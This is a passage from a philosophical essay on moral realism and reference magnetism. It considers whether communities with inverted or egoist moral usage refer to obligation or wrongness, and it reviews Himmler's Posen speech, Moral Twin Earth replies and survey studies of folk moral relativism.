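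Even if these replies eliminated every rival, the inverts' word might refer to nothing. Sayre-McCord accepts that moral words could turn out like "phlogiston", the name of a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Bentham took this view of "rights", which he called nonsense. As the realist hoped, an invert's claim that it is obligatory to drown the child would then not be true, but it would not express a false belief about obligation either. To show that it does, the realist needs positive evidence that the inverts' word is connected to obligation, such as a readiness to withdraw the word when they better understand what they have done. The revisers had that readiness, but nothing in the description of the inverts suggests that they do.

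### From our usage to the inverts'

A series of communities could run from us to the inverts, differing in their verdicts on 100 kinds of situation in which one option is obligatory and another is the worst. Community 0 gives our verdict in all of them. Community 1 calls the worst option obligatory in one kind of situation, Community 2 in two, and so on up to Community 100, the inverts. The word "obligatory" has the same role in every community.

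Each community's word has three main candidates. Obligation fits it less well as the number rises, and being the worst option fits it better. There is also a mixed property that fits every community's use perfectly: being obligatory in the kinds of situation where the community agrees with us and the worst option in the others. The mixed property is usually gerrymandered, so suppose that its eligibility is 0.1 wherever it really is mixed, and that the eligibility of obligation is 0.9. Using the override condition, we can work out which communities refer to which property for different values of w, the weight of eligibility. (Where one range ends and the next begins there is a tie, which the table leaves out.)

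| Weight and eligibility of being the worst option | Refer to obligation | Refer to the mixed property | Refer to the worst option |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5, worst option 0.9 | 0–39 | 41–59 | 61–100 |
| w = 1, worst option 0.9 | 0–49 | none | 51–100 |
| w = 1, worst option 0.5 | 0–69 | none | 71–100 |
| w = 3, worst option 0.5 | 0–100 | none | none |

If the two ends of the series are equally eligible, no weight on eligibility can move the change in reference past the halfway point, because a community that agrees with us less than half the time is closer to the other magnet. If being the worst option is less eligible than the property at our end, a heavy enough weight can keep even a community with inverted judgements referring to what we refer to. On these figures the weight has to exceed 2.5, but a weight of 1.7 was already enough to give "dinner" the wrong referent.

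Another uncomfortable consequence of the table is that a slight moral decline can eliminate a community's errors about what is obligatory. In the first row, Community 39 holds 39 false beliefs about what is obligatory, while Community 41, whose morals are slightly worse, holds none, because its word refers to a property that fits all its verdicts. As a community's morals get worse, its members make more mistakes until their word changes its referent, and then they make none.

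A realist could say that the boundary is vague. Nobody can name the generation in which Latin speakers began to speak Italian, but we don't conclude that Cicero spoke Italian. Likewise, neighbouring communities in the series may always seem to be talking about the same thing, but it doesn't follow that Community 0 and Community 100 are. Anyone who insists that neighbours always co-refer must accept that the inverts refer to obligation, and the same reasoning would show that a few grains of sand are a heap.

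This kind of vagueness threatens realism less than it may appear to, because it affects the reference of a foreign word, not whether it is wrong to drown the child. It also makes the sudden cure more gradual. In a borderline community, we could count a sentence as true only if it is true on every acceptable interpretation of "obligatory". The verdicts the community shares with us would stay true, and those it disputes would be neither true nor false. Along the series, a claim like "it is obligatory to drown him" would change from false, to neither true nor false, to true. The realist may still dislike where this change ends, because a vague boundary doesn't explain why the worst people in the series should be as accurate as the best.

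### The moral words of the SS

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke to SS generals about the murder of the Jews in a speech at Posen on 4 October 1943, and a transcript survives. He told them that they had the moral right, and the duty to their own people, to kill a people that wanted to kill them. He praised them for staying decent while doing it, apart from cases of human weakness. He added that no one had the right to take so much as a fur, a watch or a cigarette for himself, and that SS men who had done so would die.

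Part of this speech depends on the false belief that Jews were plotting to kill the Germans. Somebody who believed this could appeal to a principle of self-defence that most people accept, although hardly anyone thinks it permits killing children. (Two days later Himmler told Nazi party leaders that he had not felt entitled to kill the men and let their children grow up to take revenge.) As with the villages that disagreed about drowning a supposed poisoner, a description of use shouldn't count the part of the difference that comes from the false belief as a difference in moral standards.

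Other parts of the speech don't depend on the supposed plot. Himmler said that SS men had to be honest, decent, loyal and comradely towards people of their own blood and towards nobody else. False beliefs about race surely encouraged this principle, but someone could give up those beliefs and still hold the principle. It expresses a different standard for whom morality protects.

The Nazi regime also changed the role of some words. Victor Klemperer, a Jewish professor of Romance languages who survived the period in Dresden, kept notes on Nazi German and published them in 1947 as *LTI*. He recorded that "fanatical" went from a word of criticism to high praise. The inverts' moral words, by contrast, keep their role but are applied to different things. Nor was the change in "fanatical" part of a general inversion. Klemperer understood the new usage as exaggerating bravery, devotion and persistence,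 which people already admired.

On this evidence, the SS belongs nearer to our end of the series than to the inverts', despite what its members did. They condemned theft, cowardice and disloyalty among themselves, and Himmler defended mass murder by appealing to duty and self-defence. If we weight each verdict by the number of people it affects, the SS moves much closer to the inverts, because its rules left out most of humanity. But "duty" in the speech would refer to duty even if eligibility had only a modest weight, or perhaps none, and Himmler's claim about it was false. A speech to accomplices is poor evidence of what Himmler sincerely believed, but it is better evidence of how the generals used moral words, since he presumably chose ones he expected them to find persuasive.

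Sayre-McCord's account can also treat the case as error. Ideology, ignorance and self-interest can distort what people call just, and justice itself may still partly explain why they use the word as they do. Sayre-McCord compares people who apply "gold" to whatever glitters. Whether they are referring to gold depends largely on whether they would change their criteria if they learned more about the stuff. For the SS, the corresponding question is what its members would have said about their duty if they had given up their false beliefs. Some might have changed their minds and others not, and we can't tell from the speech how many of each there were.

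### What a word refers to as a moral question

Placing a community in the series required assumptions about which acts really are obligatory. Some realists, including Sayre-McCord, David Copp and David Brink, embrace this and propose, in different ways, that what a community's moral words refer to is partly a moral question.

Sayre-McCord holds that moral theory settles what the moral kinds are, and supports this by predicting that people's views about translation match their views about value. Someone who really believes that only pleasure is good should say that a community whose use of "good" responds to something else isn't talking about goodness. Sayre-McCord thinks that people who resist this conclusion tend to reject the theory that only pleasure is good. If the prediction is correct, we rely on moral beliefs when we decide what others mean, although this doesn't show that we ought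 to.

McPherson worries that moral enquiry might differ from place to place. Golub replies that, on Sayre-McCord's view, the theory that matters is the one that is in fact best, whatever any community believes about it. Another objection is that the account uses moral terms to explain what moral terms refer to. Golub replies that we may use our own concepts to work out their referents, even if the result only confirms what we already thought. Still, two historians who disagreed about ethics could agree on every fact about a dead society and disagree about how to translate its word for "duty".

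Sayre-McCord's account requires the use of a moral word to respond to new information about the kind it refers to. What is obligatory regulates the inverts' use of "prohibited" extremely well. If an invert is told that an act would save a child's life, she will immediately call it prohibited. So unless this regulation is somehow not "appropriate", the account has the surprising result that her word "prohibited" refers to obligation and she disagrees with us only about what to do.

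The account also struggles with the Honor Code community. As Golub argues, it is implausible that one moral kind regulates both their use of "wrong" and ours. One could define the kinds more loosely, so that rightness is whatever promotes social cohesion, which might be maximising happiness among us and preserving honour among them. But then preserving honour really would be right for them because of how they live. Golub rejects this as relativism, and it would remove the error that the realist wanted to find in their judgements.

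Brink's proposal doesn't require speakers to make accurate moral judgements at all. They need only intend to pick out whatever makes actions justifiable to other people, and we learn what that is from moral theory. Copp's version gives human flourishing a similar role. Horgan and Timmons object that more than one property could satisfy such notions, just as more than one could satisfy moral platitudes. Golub replies that a correct moral theory would presumably show which property really satisfies them.

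A community that openly ignores the interests of some groups is a harder case for Brink. Golub suggests that its members might intend to pick out what makes actions justifiable to everyone with full moral status. This fits the Posen speech well, since Himmler treated Jews and Slavs as people to whom nobody owed a justification. On Golub's amended version of Brink's view, Himmler was talking about rightness but was wrong about who has full moral status.

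The amendment doesn't help with the inverts, who may have inverted "justifiable" along with everything else. An invert who says that drowning the child is justifiable to him might mean that nothing could be less justifiable to him. If normative role determines what the intention is about, as Golub thinks, all the communities in the series have the same concept of obligation. And if the correct moral theory picks out the same property for everyone, even Community 100 refers to obligation. Then reference doesn't change along the series and moral error doesn't suddenly disappear, but only because the way people apply the word never affected what it refers to. A defender of reference magnetism who gives use some weight can't accept that, and still has to say how far along the series magnetism can keep reference the same.

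## Communities whose usage fits a different elite property

The inverts' moral judgements fit the property of being the worst available option, which may not be elite at all. Other communities could have moral views that fit a property scientists already use to explain things. That property would fit their usage better than the realist's magnet does, and it might be just as eligible.

### One elite property near our use of "ought"

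Dunaway and McPherson's explanation of Moral Twin Earth relies on Uniqueness, the assumption that one property near our use of "ought" is far more elite than any other nearby. If so, people can change their minds about many acts without changing what "ought" refers to, because the other properties that fit their new opinions are much less elite.

Dunaway (2016), in *Realism, Meta-semantics, and Risk*, compares words that seem to have an elite property close to their usage with words that don't. Suppose one community applies "charge" only to things that are charged, and another also applies it to neutrons. When somebody from the second community says that a neutron is charged and somebody from the first denies it, they disagree. But if two communities differ only in whether they count couscous dishes as "salad", neither is mistaken. The same goes for "red" if one community applies it to surfaces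 that reflect light of 610 nanometres and the other starts at 620. Charge is much more elite than the property that includes neutrons, whereas no salad property is much more elite than the others. Dunaway expects "ought" to be moderately stable, meaning that its referent stays the same through small changes in use but not through every change.

Uniqueness concerns only the properties near our own use. Imagine people who apply the word "gold" to silver and never feel any need to take it back. They surely mean silver. Gold is highly elite, but so is silver, and silver fits their use far better. A community's moral word could escape a moral magnet in the same way if the community's verdicts fit another equally elite property.

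Schroeter and Schroeter worry in *Normative realism* that such elite properties may be abundant. Suppose that conventional morality, the maximising of preferences, human flourishing and the categorical imperative all mark real divisions in the world. Then being elite won't single out any one of them. Some of these properties come close to fitting our own use of "ought", so the worry threatens Uniqueness. If two of them are about equally elite, a modest change in our opinions could change which property our "ought" refers to.

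Dunaway and McPherson hold that elite properties must feature in a serious science. In reply, Williams suggests in *Normative Reference Magnets*, they needn't grant that conventional morality features in one unless what convention permits turns out to be what is really permissible. But anthropologists explain a lot of behaviour by what a society's conventions allow, and economists explain a lot by what people prefer, so the reply requires some reason to discount these explanations.

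### The egoists

Williams thinks this kind of objection is fatal in any case, and describes a community of egoists to show why. They use "wrong" with the same normative role as ours. They blame people they judge to have acted wrongly without an excuse, and don't blame people they judge to have done nothing wrong. But they believe the right thing for anyone to do is whatever is best for that person. Suppose Anna finds a full wallet in an empty street and returns it, although she is behind with her rent and nobody would have known. Her egoist neighbours say this was wrong and blame her for it.

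The egoists' use of "wrong" best fits the property of failing to do what is best for oneself (the self-interest property). Assume again that Kant was right and that wrongness is the Kantian property. Many of the egoists' verdicts, including the one about Anna, are then false if their word refers to wrongness, so use favours the self-interest property. Economists and psychologists explain a great deal by self-interest, and philosophers need it for their theories of prudence. If a basic explanatory role in a serious discipline is enough to make a property as elite as any other, the self-interest property is as elite as wrongness, whether or not the egoists know it. Eligibility then favours neither candidate, so the egoists' word refers to the self-interest property. Their claim that Anna acted wrongly is therefore true, as is our claim that she didn't.

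Realists introduced reference magnets to avoid this result. Giving eligibility more weight doesn't help, because it can't favor one equally eligible candidate over another.

How far a community's usage diverges from ours may then matter less than which property it diverges towards. Suppose that w is 0.5, that the Kantian property has an eligibility of 0.9, and that fit is scored by verdicts alone. One community has erratic views and is wrong about 35 acts in 100. Its verdicts perfectly fit a gerrymandered property with an eligibility of 0.1. The difference in eligibility can override a gap in fit of up to 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, and the gap here is only 0.35, so these people refer to wrongness and are often mistaken. Another community consists of egoists who live where honesty and kindness nearly always pay, so they are wrong about only five acts in 100. If the self-interest property also has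 an eligibility of 0.9, their word refers to that property, even though their moral verdicts are much more accurate than the first community's.

Williams calls the problem "a structural defect, not a puncture to be patched". On any account of eligibility, if some property of actions other than wrongness is maximally eligible, we can imagine people who mistake it for the property that makes acts wrong. Besides imprudence, Williams's candidates include being caused by certain chemical agents and being selected by people's quick but faulty rules of thumb. It is hard to think of an account of eliteness that would count wrongness as elite but none of these.

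The case requires thoroughgoing egoists. Many people who say they believe in egoism would hesitate to blame Anna, and would still call it wrong to poison a rich uncle after learning that they could get away with it. As with the revisers, the Kantian property might best fit such people's usage as a whole. But we can imagine egoists who would poison the uncle and blame anyone who didn't.

### Whether self-interest is as elite as wrongness

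Williams reads Dunaway and McPherson as holding that the basic properties of any serious science are perfectly elite, which would make the two candidates equally elite. But Dunaway and McPherson also believe in degrees of eliteness that nothing further explains, and they say that two properties can play similar explanatory roles in psychology without being equally elite overall. A psychologist who studies children's fears might find the category "creepy-crawly" as useful as the category "spider", but being a spider is still the more elite property, as we can tell from biology. Likewise, wrongness might be more elite than self-interest even if the two might be equally useful for explaining how people behave.

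For the egoists to refer to the Kantian property, it must be more elite than the self-interest property, by an amount that depends on how much weight eligibility has relative to fit with use. Suppose the Kantian property has an eligibility of 0.9 and the self-interest property fits the egoists' use better by 0.4.

| Eligibility of the self-interest property | Weight above which the egoists refer to wrongness |
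|---|---|
| 0.9 | no weight is enough |
| 0.8 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |

Williams's argument therefore does not require wrongness and self-interest to be exactly equally elite. If eliteness has any weight below 1.7, the weight that gave "dinner" the wrong referent, the egoists are talking about wrongness only if the self-interest property scores less than about 0.66 for eliteness. So the realist has to show that wrongness is much more elite than self-interest.

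Dunaway and McPherson's reply is principled, because it follows from a general view about how we learn which properties are elite, and someone with no interest in ethics could accept that view because of the spider case. However, the reply shows only that the two properties could differ in eliteness, and the difference might favour self-interest. If we judge eliteness by how many disciplines use a property, self-interest seems more elite, because it is used in economics, psychology and the theory of prudence, while wrongness is little used outside ethics. If we judge it by whether we can reasonably generalise about a property from past cases, Williams points out that wrongness, failing to maximise pleasure and failing to maximise self-interest all qualify.

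The realist could say that the role of wrongness in ethics counts for more than the role of self-interest in other fields. But the egoists also have moral philosophers, who put self-interest at the centre of ethics. Van Roojen could reply that success in economics doesn't make a property eligible by the standards of ethics, but would again have to say who is practising ethics properly. The realist could also insist that wrongness is far more elite, as a basic fact. This is consistent and may even be true, but its main attraction is that it makes the egoists wrong about Anna. The realist would have to make the same claim about every other property of actions that people could mistake for wrongness.

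### Properties that our world lacks

Even if the realist is right that no other property of actions in our world is nearly as elite as wrongness, other possible worlds might contain fundamental properties that ours lacks, which Lewis called alien properties. In one such world, some acts might disturb a field unknown to our physics, and people might call exactly those acts "wrong". If disturbing the field is as elite a property as having charge, their word could refer to that property.

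An objector might argue that, for every community, there must be a possible world where an elite property fits its moral verdicts. Many metaphysicians accept a principle of recombination, on which fundamental properties can occur in any arrangement. If this holds for alien properties too, then for any pattern of moral verdicts, including the inverts', some possible world contains an alien property with exactly that pattern. No magnet would then be guaranteed to correct a community's verdicts, since every community would have a counterpart in some world with the same verdicts and an elite property that matches them.

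The realist can reject the principles about possibility on which this argument depends. Recombination by itself only rearranges the properties our world contains. Adding new ones requires a further principle, and so does the claim that they could belong to things as complicated as acts. Besides, a realist who counts wrongness as elite already denies that all elite properties can vary independently, because two acts alike in every other respect can't differ in whether they are wrong. If elite properties of acts depend on the acts' other features in this way, we can't assume that there is an elite property for every pattern of verdicts.

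That reply defeats the general argument but doesn't show that alien rivals are impossible. An alien rival may also fit a community's usage less well than it first seems to. If the people in the example would still call cruelty wrong where the field was absent, disturbing the field fits their principles poorly. If they would instead stop calling an act wrong whenever their instruments detected no disturbance, they resemble Putnam's speakers with their samples of water, and it is not so surprising that their word refers to disturbing the field.

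### Accepting that some communities refer to something else

A realist could also let reference differ between some possible communities. In *Reality and Morality*, Dunaway (2020) argues against Universal Disagreement, the thesis that any two possible users of moral language can genuinely disagree. Moral Twin Earth makes this thesis tempting, because the twins follow a different moral theory and still disagree with us. But Dunaway thinks two communities can each use a word with a moral role and still not disagree, if they differ in what else they use the word for. To make up an example, a community might use a single word both to blame one another and to say how they wish the world were, so that they call it "wrong" when an earthquake destroys a village. An Earthling who replied that earthquakes can't do wrong would have misunderstood them.

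In the chapter *Magnetism and Practical Terms*, Dunaway argues that people who apply "right" to the wrong acts still refer to rightness if the only properties that fit their use better are non-elite, but that some possible users may refer to another elite property instead. Dunaway thinks that anyone who accepts reference magnetism should expect such exceptions. We learn which properties are elite by seeing which ones feature in the generalisations of true theories. Moral theorists study not only right action but also the best way for the world to be and the best principles for agents of limited abilities to reason with, and each of these enquiries may have its own elite property.

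This gives the realist a limit on override that doesn't rest on intuitions about particular communities. The limit depends on where the other elite properties are, and we could in principle find that out without asking whether the egoists seem to disagree with us. But it may fall in an awkward place, because Dunaway's exceptions are communities that put moral words to additional uses, while the egoists use "wrong" just as we do and have a different theory of what is wrong. The same is true of the twins, and reference magnetism was supposed to explain how they disagree with us. Unless self-interest is much less elite than rightness, Dunaway has to add the egoists to the exceptions, and egoism becomes a moral theory that is true whenever a whole community believes it.

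Accepting such exceptions needn't make someone less of a realist. Eklund holds that an ardent realist, who thinks that reality favours certain ways of acting, is committed to referential normativity. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that accepting the thesis does nothing to secure ardent realism. Still, rejecting it has a drawback, which Dunaway illustrates with Eklund's character Bad Guy, who uses "ought" much as the inverts use "obligatory". If his word doesn't refer to obligation, he can speak truly when he says "one ought not to give money to the poor".

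### Two communities that both speak truly

Timothy Williamson doesn't think this kind of result threatens realism. Williamson's *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (2021) answers an argument by Sharon Street, a critic of realism about value, and the book *Good as Usual* (2025) repeats the answer. Street considers a view on which a community's attitudes determine which natural property its word "good" stands for, so that our word stands for one property, N, and another community's for a different one, N*. Street objects that the two communities merely talk past each other and that neither can accuse the other of a mistake, and concludes that the view isn't really a form of realism.

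Williamson replies that both communities may be stating facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If we had used the numeral "2" to mean three, "E = mc²" would have expressed something false, but this shows only that we choose what our symbols mean, not that the laws of physics depend on our choices. Similarly, whether returning the wallet was bad for Anna doesn't depend on what the egoists think, and whether it violated the categorical imperative doesn't depend on what we think. Clarke-Doane accepts this reply but thinks it leaves open what to do. He notes that Boyd made much the same point in 1988.

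Williamson admits that a word for a property that matters only to one group is somewhat parochial, but denies that this makes truth relative. When a leopard chases an impala, we might put their attitudes into words by saying that the leopard judges its catching the impala to be good and the impala judges it to be bad. Both are right, because each judgement concerns the animal's own needs, and what nourishes or harms an animal is not a matter of opinion. Williamson thinks much human evaluation is similar. Each army in a battle calls its own victory good, and needn't think the enemy is mistaken to call it bad.

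The comparison doesn't suit the egoists very well. The leopard's "good" means something like "good for the leopard", whereas an egoist holds everybody to one standard, as we do. She would say, in the same sense of "ought", that the leopard ought to chase and the impala ought to run, and she blames Anna for neglecting Anna's interests, not the speaker's. Williamson is aware that many philosophers consider this kind of universality essential to morality, and he allows that words without it may count as evaluative but not strictly moral. The realism he defends against Street requires only that some evaluative facts hold independently of our evaluative attitudes. A realist who wants the egoists to be wrong about Anna needs more than that. The most Williamson offers such a realist is that N and N* need not be equally natural, so the two communities could still argue about whose word marks the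 more natural distinction.

### Magnets that depend on a word's role

Williams does want the egoists to be wrong about Anna, and gets this result by giving up the idea that elite properties attract words independently of how people use them. As in the Honor Code case, Williams looks for the interpretation on which people respond best to reasons. An egoist's judgement that Anna's act was "wrong" leads the egoist directly to blame Anna. If the judgement is that Anna violated the categorical imperative, it is false, but blame is a reasonable response to it. If the judgement is that Anna failed to look after herself, it is true, but blame is an unreasonable response, since nobody deserves blame merely for being imprudent. So "wrong" refers to wrongness, however elite self-interest may be. Weatherson's explanation of why "green" doesn't mean grue has the same form. Wrongness is a magnet for words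 that people use to assign blame, and greenness for words that they use to generalise.

Williams accepts that this kind of stability also has exceptions, which depend more on how people reason than on which acts they condemn. Sally is a utilitarian who reached her view by thinking about cases and arguing with friends, so her belief that it is wrong to fail to maximise pleasure is reasonable but mistaken. Suzy moves straight from "this didn't maximise pleasure" to "this was wrong", and nothing could make her stop. No interpretation of her word makes it reasonable both to reason this way and to blame people for what she calls "wrong", so Williams concludes that the word doesn't determinately refer to wrongness. An egoist persuaded by arguments would be like Sally, and one whose egoism no argument could change would be like Suzy. Schroeter and Schroeter might still object that a word's role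 contains too little information to pick out a referent. Williams gets the missing information from moral premises about what deserves blame, and an egoist would reject those premises.

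## Checking a verdict against disagreement and moral knowledge

A theory of reference that assigns a meaning to a community's word "wrong" needs an independent check, and philosophers have mostly used disagreement. If we seem to contradict the egoists when we say that Anna did nothing wrong, a theory on which both sides speak truly is probably mistaken. But this check is only as reliable as our judgements about who disagrees with whom, and some philosophers think those judgements are weak evidence when the other community is imaginary.

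### Judging disagreement in a language nobody speaks

Dowell (2014), in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth*, observes that linguists don't rely on evidence of this kind. They study how speakers use their own words and which uses sound acceptable to them, whereas moral philosophers ask English speakers whether they could disagree with people whose language, by stipulation, no English speaker knows.

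Putnam's case looks similar, but there an English speaker judges whether XYZ is water by applying a word she has mastered. In Moral Twin Earth, she has to judge whether her word and a foreign one mean the same. Even if mastering "water" gave her some implicit grasp of what makes a liquid water, she wouldn't know from that which similarities between two languages are enough for their words to mean the same. Dowell points out that no one expects this knowledge of somebody who can use the word "elm".

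Facts about children make the demand look even less reasonable. The average child has learned about 60,000 words by the end of high school, many of them after a single encounter, and blind children learn words as fast as sighted ones. Children learn moral words early, so if using "wrong" competently required knowing which foreign words it could contradict, a small child would need the skills of a linguist deciphering an unknown language. Dowell prefers an account drawn from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on which a word's meaning depends on what has kept people using it. For example, when a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers take cover. Most slaps are false alarms, but the slap still means danger because taking cover is useful only when there is danger. On this account, a competent speaker needs only some fallible way of keeping track of what her word is about. A blind child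 can keep track of water well enough by its taste and feel, from baths and cups.

Dowell's argument is more convincing about imaginary languages than about real ones. Interpreters and bilingual children constantly judge whether foreigners are disagreeing with them, and other people correct their mistakes, but no one can correct a judgement about the twins. The argument doesn't help defenders of reference magnetism, because it weakens the case against Boyd and so the main reason for introducing magnets into ethics. It also weakens the intuition that the exercise enthusiasts are not talking about morality, which is one of the few intuitions that suggest a limit on override.

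### Whether Boyd's account fails the check

Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, argues that Boyd's account can pass the test of disagreement without reference magnetism. Boyd holds that a word refers to a property only if what people say with it tends to become truer of that property over time. So if the Earthlings and the twins would come to agree by continuing to reason without bias or self-interest, the same property has very likely regulated both words all along, and on Boyd's account both words refer to it.

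If their opinions would never converge, at most one community is getting closer to the truth about goodness, and something must explain why the other is not. Perhaps its word has a different normative role, it started with too many false beliefs, or its methods for thinking about goodness are unreliable. Väyrynen thinks that once we give any of these explanations, it is no longer obvious that the two communities are talking about the same thing. That other community might be using good methods to investigate a different property, "quoodness".

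Someone might object that both communities could become steadily more accurate about the acts that have both the consequentialist and the deontological property, yet never agree about the rest. Väyrynen replies that they would also differ about the acts that have both properties. Suppose somebody keeps a promise and everyone is happier for it. The Earthling says keeping it wouldn't have been good if it had made people miserable, and the twin says it still would have been. They can't both be right about goodness, so this is another case of opinions failing to converge.

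It isn't clear that unreliable methods make co-reference doubtful. An astrologer has hopeless methods for finding out what Mars does but is still talking about Mars, though she can point at Mars and no one can point at goodness. Väyrynen's defence is also weakest in the cases where realists most want help. The revisers in the Honor Code case might well come to agree with us, but the diehards would not, and Väyrynen concludes only that our intuitions about the diehards are unclear.

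### Disagreeing without meaning the same thing

Elliott and Isserow use ordinary beliefs to separate disagreement from shared meaning, whereas earlier attempts used attitudes or arguments about how to use a word. They imagine a visitor who says that it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun. His horrified host argues with him until she discovers that in his language "conscious" means "able to speak". The two have misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because he thinks it is fine to torture a being that can talk and she doesn't.

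Two people can even disagree when everything they say is true. In another of their examples, a match will begin the next time it rains. A man sees storm clouds to the east and says that the match will begin soon. The woman beside him replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both remarks may be true if there are other clouds that neither has noticed, but she has still expressed her belief that he is wrong.

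The same could be true of an Earthling who calls giving to charity "obligatory" and a twin who denies that it is "obligatory". Suppose the word refers to different properties on the two planets and both speakers are right. The Earthling also believes that people usually have especially weighty reasons, apart from self-interest, to give to charity, and the twin believes they don't. These beliefs conflict even though none of their moral words refers to the same property on both planets.

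This works only if they mean the same by "reason". Elliott and Isserow argue that people could have the idea of a reason without any moral ideas, since a society of purely self-interested people would still weigh reasons. That seems right, but it doesn't show that two communities with different habits of weighing reasons are weighing the same thing. Golub raised the same difficulty about "should". A realist might posit a reference magnet for "reason". Magnetism would then have to explain the reference of fewer words, but the question of how much divergent usage it can override would remain.

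If people can disagree in any of these ways, disagreement between two communities doesn't show that a magnet has given their words the same referent. The realist needs evidence that one of the communities is mistaken.

### The alien nurse

In *One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases*, Sinhababu looks for that evidence without using a second speaker. An astronaut wakes up in an alien hospital after a crash, and the nurse tells her that her home is one of two nearly identical planets. On one, total happiness regulates people's moral concepts, and on the other, treating people as ends in themselves does. To find out which is her home, the nurse asks whether it would be right to push a man off a bridge if his body would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. The astronaut says it would be wrong. The nurse then learns that the astronaut comes from the happiness planet, so the crash must have scrambled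 her moral judgement.

Boyd's account seems to imply that the astronaut should conclude that pushing the man is right, but Sinhababu thinks she should not. She would react differently to news about water. If she remembered water as H2O and learned that XYZ regulated the word "water" at home, she would accept that water is XYZ. She would also accept that her friend Ben is tall if she remembered him as short and learned that the man she had always called "Ben" was tall.

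Nobody in this story disagrees, and the astronaut answers in her own words, as Putnam's speakers do, so Dowell's complaint about foreign languages doesn't apply. Sinhababu adds that Millikan's account agrees with our intuitions about water, so a follower of Millikan should explain why our intuitions would be right about water but wrong about the bridge. The challenge is fair, but agreeing with a theory in one case doesn't make intuition reliable in others.

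In Sinhababu's other case, someone expects her society to outgrow its old prejudices, until politicians start winning high office by promoting them. She wonders whether, over the whole of history, gender, class and race might be the strongest influences on what people call "right". If they were, Boyd's account would seem to make sexism and racism right. Sinhababu thinks a dystopian future should not be able to change what is right.

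Reference magnetism does better than Boyd's account in both cases, if the magnet is strong enough, because neither the astronaut's home planet nor the politicians' success affects which properties are elite. But suppose the nurse instead reports that philosophers on her planet have proved that maximising happiness is by far the most elite property near the astronaut's use of "right". It is hard to see why this should change the astronaut's mind about the bridge either. Dunaway and McPherson could again reply that nobody can prove this without moral arguments, and that the astronaut should ask to hear them.

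### What people say about distant communities

Surveys provide evidence beyond philosophers' reports of what seems natural to say. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), gave 223 students at Baruch College in New York two stories. In one, Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a random passer-by. A classmate thinks the act was wrong, and someone else thinks it was permissible. Depending on the version, the second person is another student, a member of an isolated Amazonian warrior tribe called the Mamilons, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial with no interest in friendship or love whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

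The students rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two must be wrong. The average rating was 5.4 for the fellow student, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. A sample of 151 students in Singapore showed the same pattern, with a smaller effect. FORRT's *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists one later attempt to replicate the finding, which succeeded.

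Khoo and Knobe, in *Moral disagreement and moral semantics* (2018), used the knife story to test whether people who thought both speakers might be correct also thought the speakers disagreed. In their first experiment, with 248 people, Jim overhears somebody say that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and interrupts, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." Each participant rated either whether at least one speaker must be incorrect or whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No". In the second experiment, with 521 people, Jim left out the "No", and some participants rated directly whether the two speakers disagreed.

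| Who sees nothing wrong | Sarkissian and colleagues: one must be wrong | First experiment: one must be incorrect | First experiment: "No" is appropriate | Second experiment: one must be incorrect | Second experiment: they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from Jim's (or the classmate's) culture | 5.4 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Someone from an Amazonian tribe | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
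| An extraterrestrial | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

As the speaker became more alien, people grew less sure that anyone had to be mistaken, but they still said that the two disagreed. A third experiment, with 299 people, suggests that morality plays some part in this. When an extraterrestrial denied that Dylan had done wrong, answers averaged 5.1 on the "No" question and 3.7 on the question about being incorrect. When one said that Napoleon used to go into battle on a helicopter, the averages were 5.6 and 5.2.

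Khoo and Knobe explain this by what people do when they make a claim. If one friend says "Let's get a coffee" and another says "No, let's get a beer", their proposals are incompatible, but neither has said anything false. Moral claims may conflict in a similar way. If so, the impression that we disagree with a distant community is much weaker evidence for a magnet than realists supposed, because people have that impression even when they doubt that anybody is mistaken.

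In *Folk Moral Objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) suspect that participants were thinking of two different acts. The story gives few details about the stabbing, so a participant might suppose that the Mamilon took it for a ritual the victim had consented to, or for a deserved punishment. The Mamilon and the classmate could then both be right, because their disagreement would come from different beliefs about the act, as when two villages disagree about drowning a woman only because one of them thinks she is a poisoner. Sousa and colleagues repeated the original study, asked participants how they thought the alien had understood the act, and found support for their suspicion. In later studies they described the act more fully and varied whether the alien could understand it. With these changes, a high proportion of participants said that only one side was correct.

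The Pentars also differ from us in more than their verdicts. Someone might reasonably doubt that a creature who cares mainly about pentagons has a word for moral permissibility. If it calls "permissible" whatever doesn't harm the pentagons, it may well be right about Dylan, just as the exercise enthusiasts may be right about the gym. The extraterrestrial version changed both the speaker's distance from us and the word's likely normative role, so the low ratings don't show that people would judge a community as leniently if its word had the same normative role as ours.

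Beebe (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Folk Indexical Moral Relativism*, interprets the ratings differently. Agreeing that one of two speakers must be wrong does not commit anyone to objective moral truth. If two Americans disagree about which side of the road to drive on, one of them is wrong, even though the rule is a convention. Beebe thinks the surveys show whether people believe that two conflicting moral claims can both be true. On Beebe's account, the best explanation of the results is that "wrong", rather like "I", refers to different things when different people say it. The word would then have no single referent for a reference magnet to secure, even within English. But cultural distance alone doesn't always lead people to say that both sides can be right. In an earlier study by Shaun Nichols, whose wording Beebe quotes, two men from different cultures argue about hitting people.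 Sarkissian and colleagues report that about 78% of participants said one man was right and the other wrong.

Other surveys also make it hard to treat co-reference as common sense. In a study by Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) reports that people treat consensus as evidence about whether a moral claim is true for everyone, and that those who reject universal truth still tend to regard highly atypical positions as mistaken.

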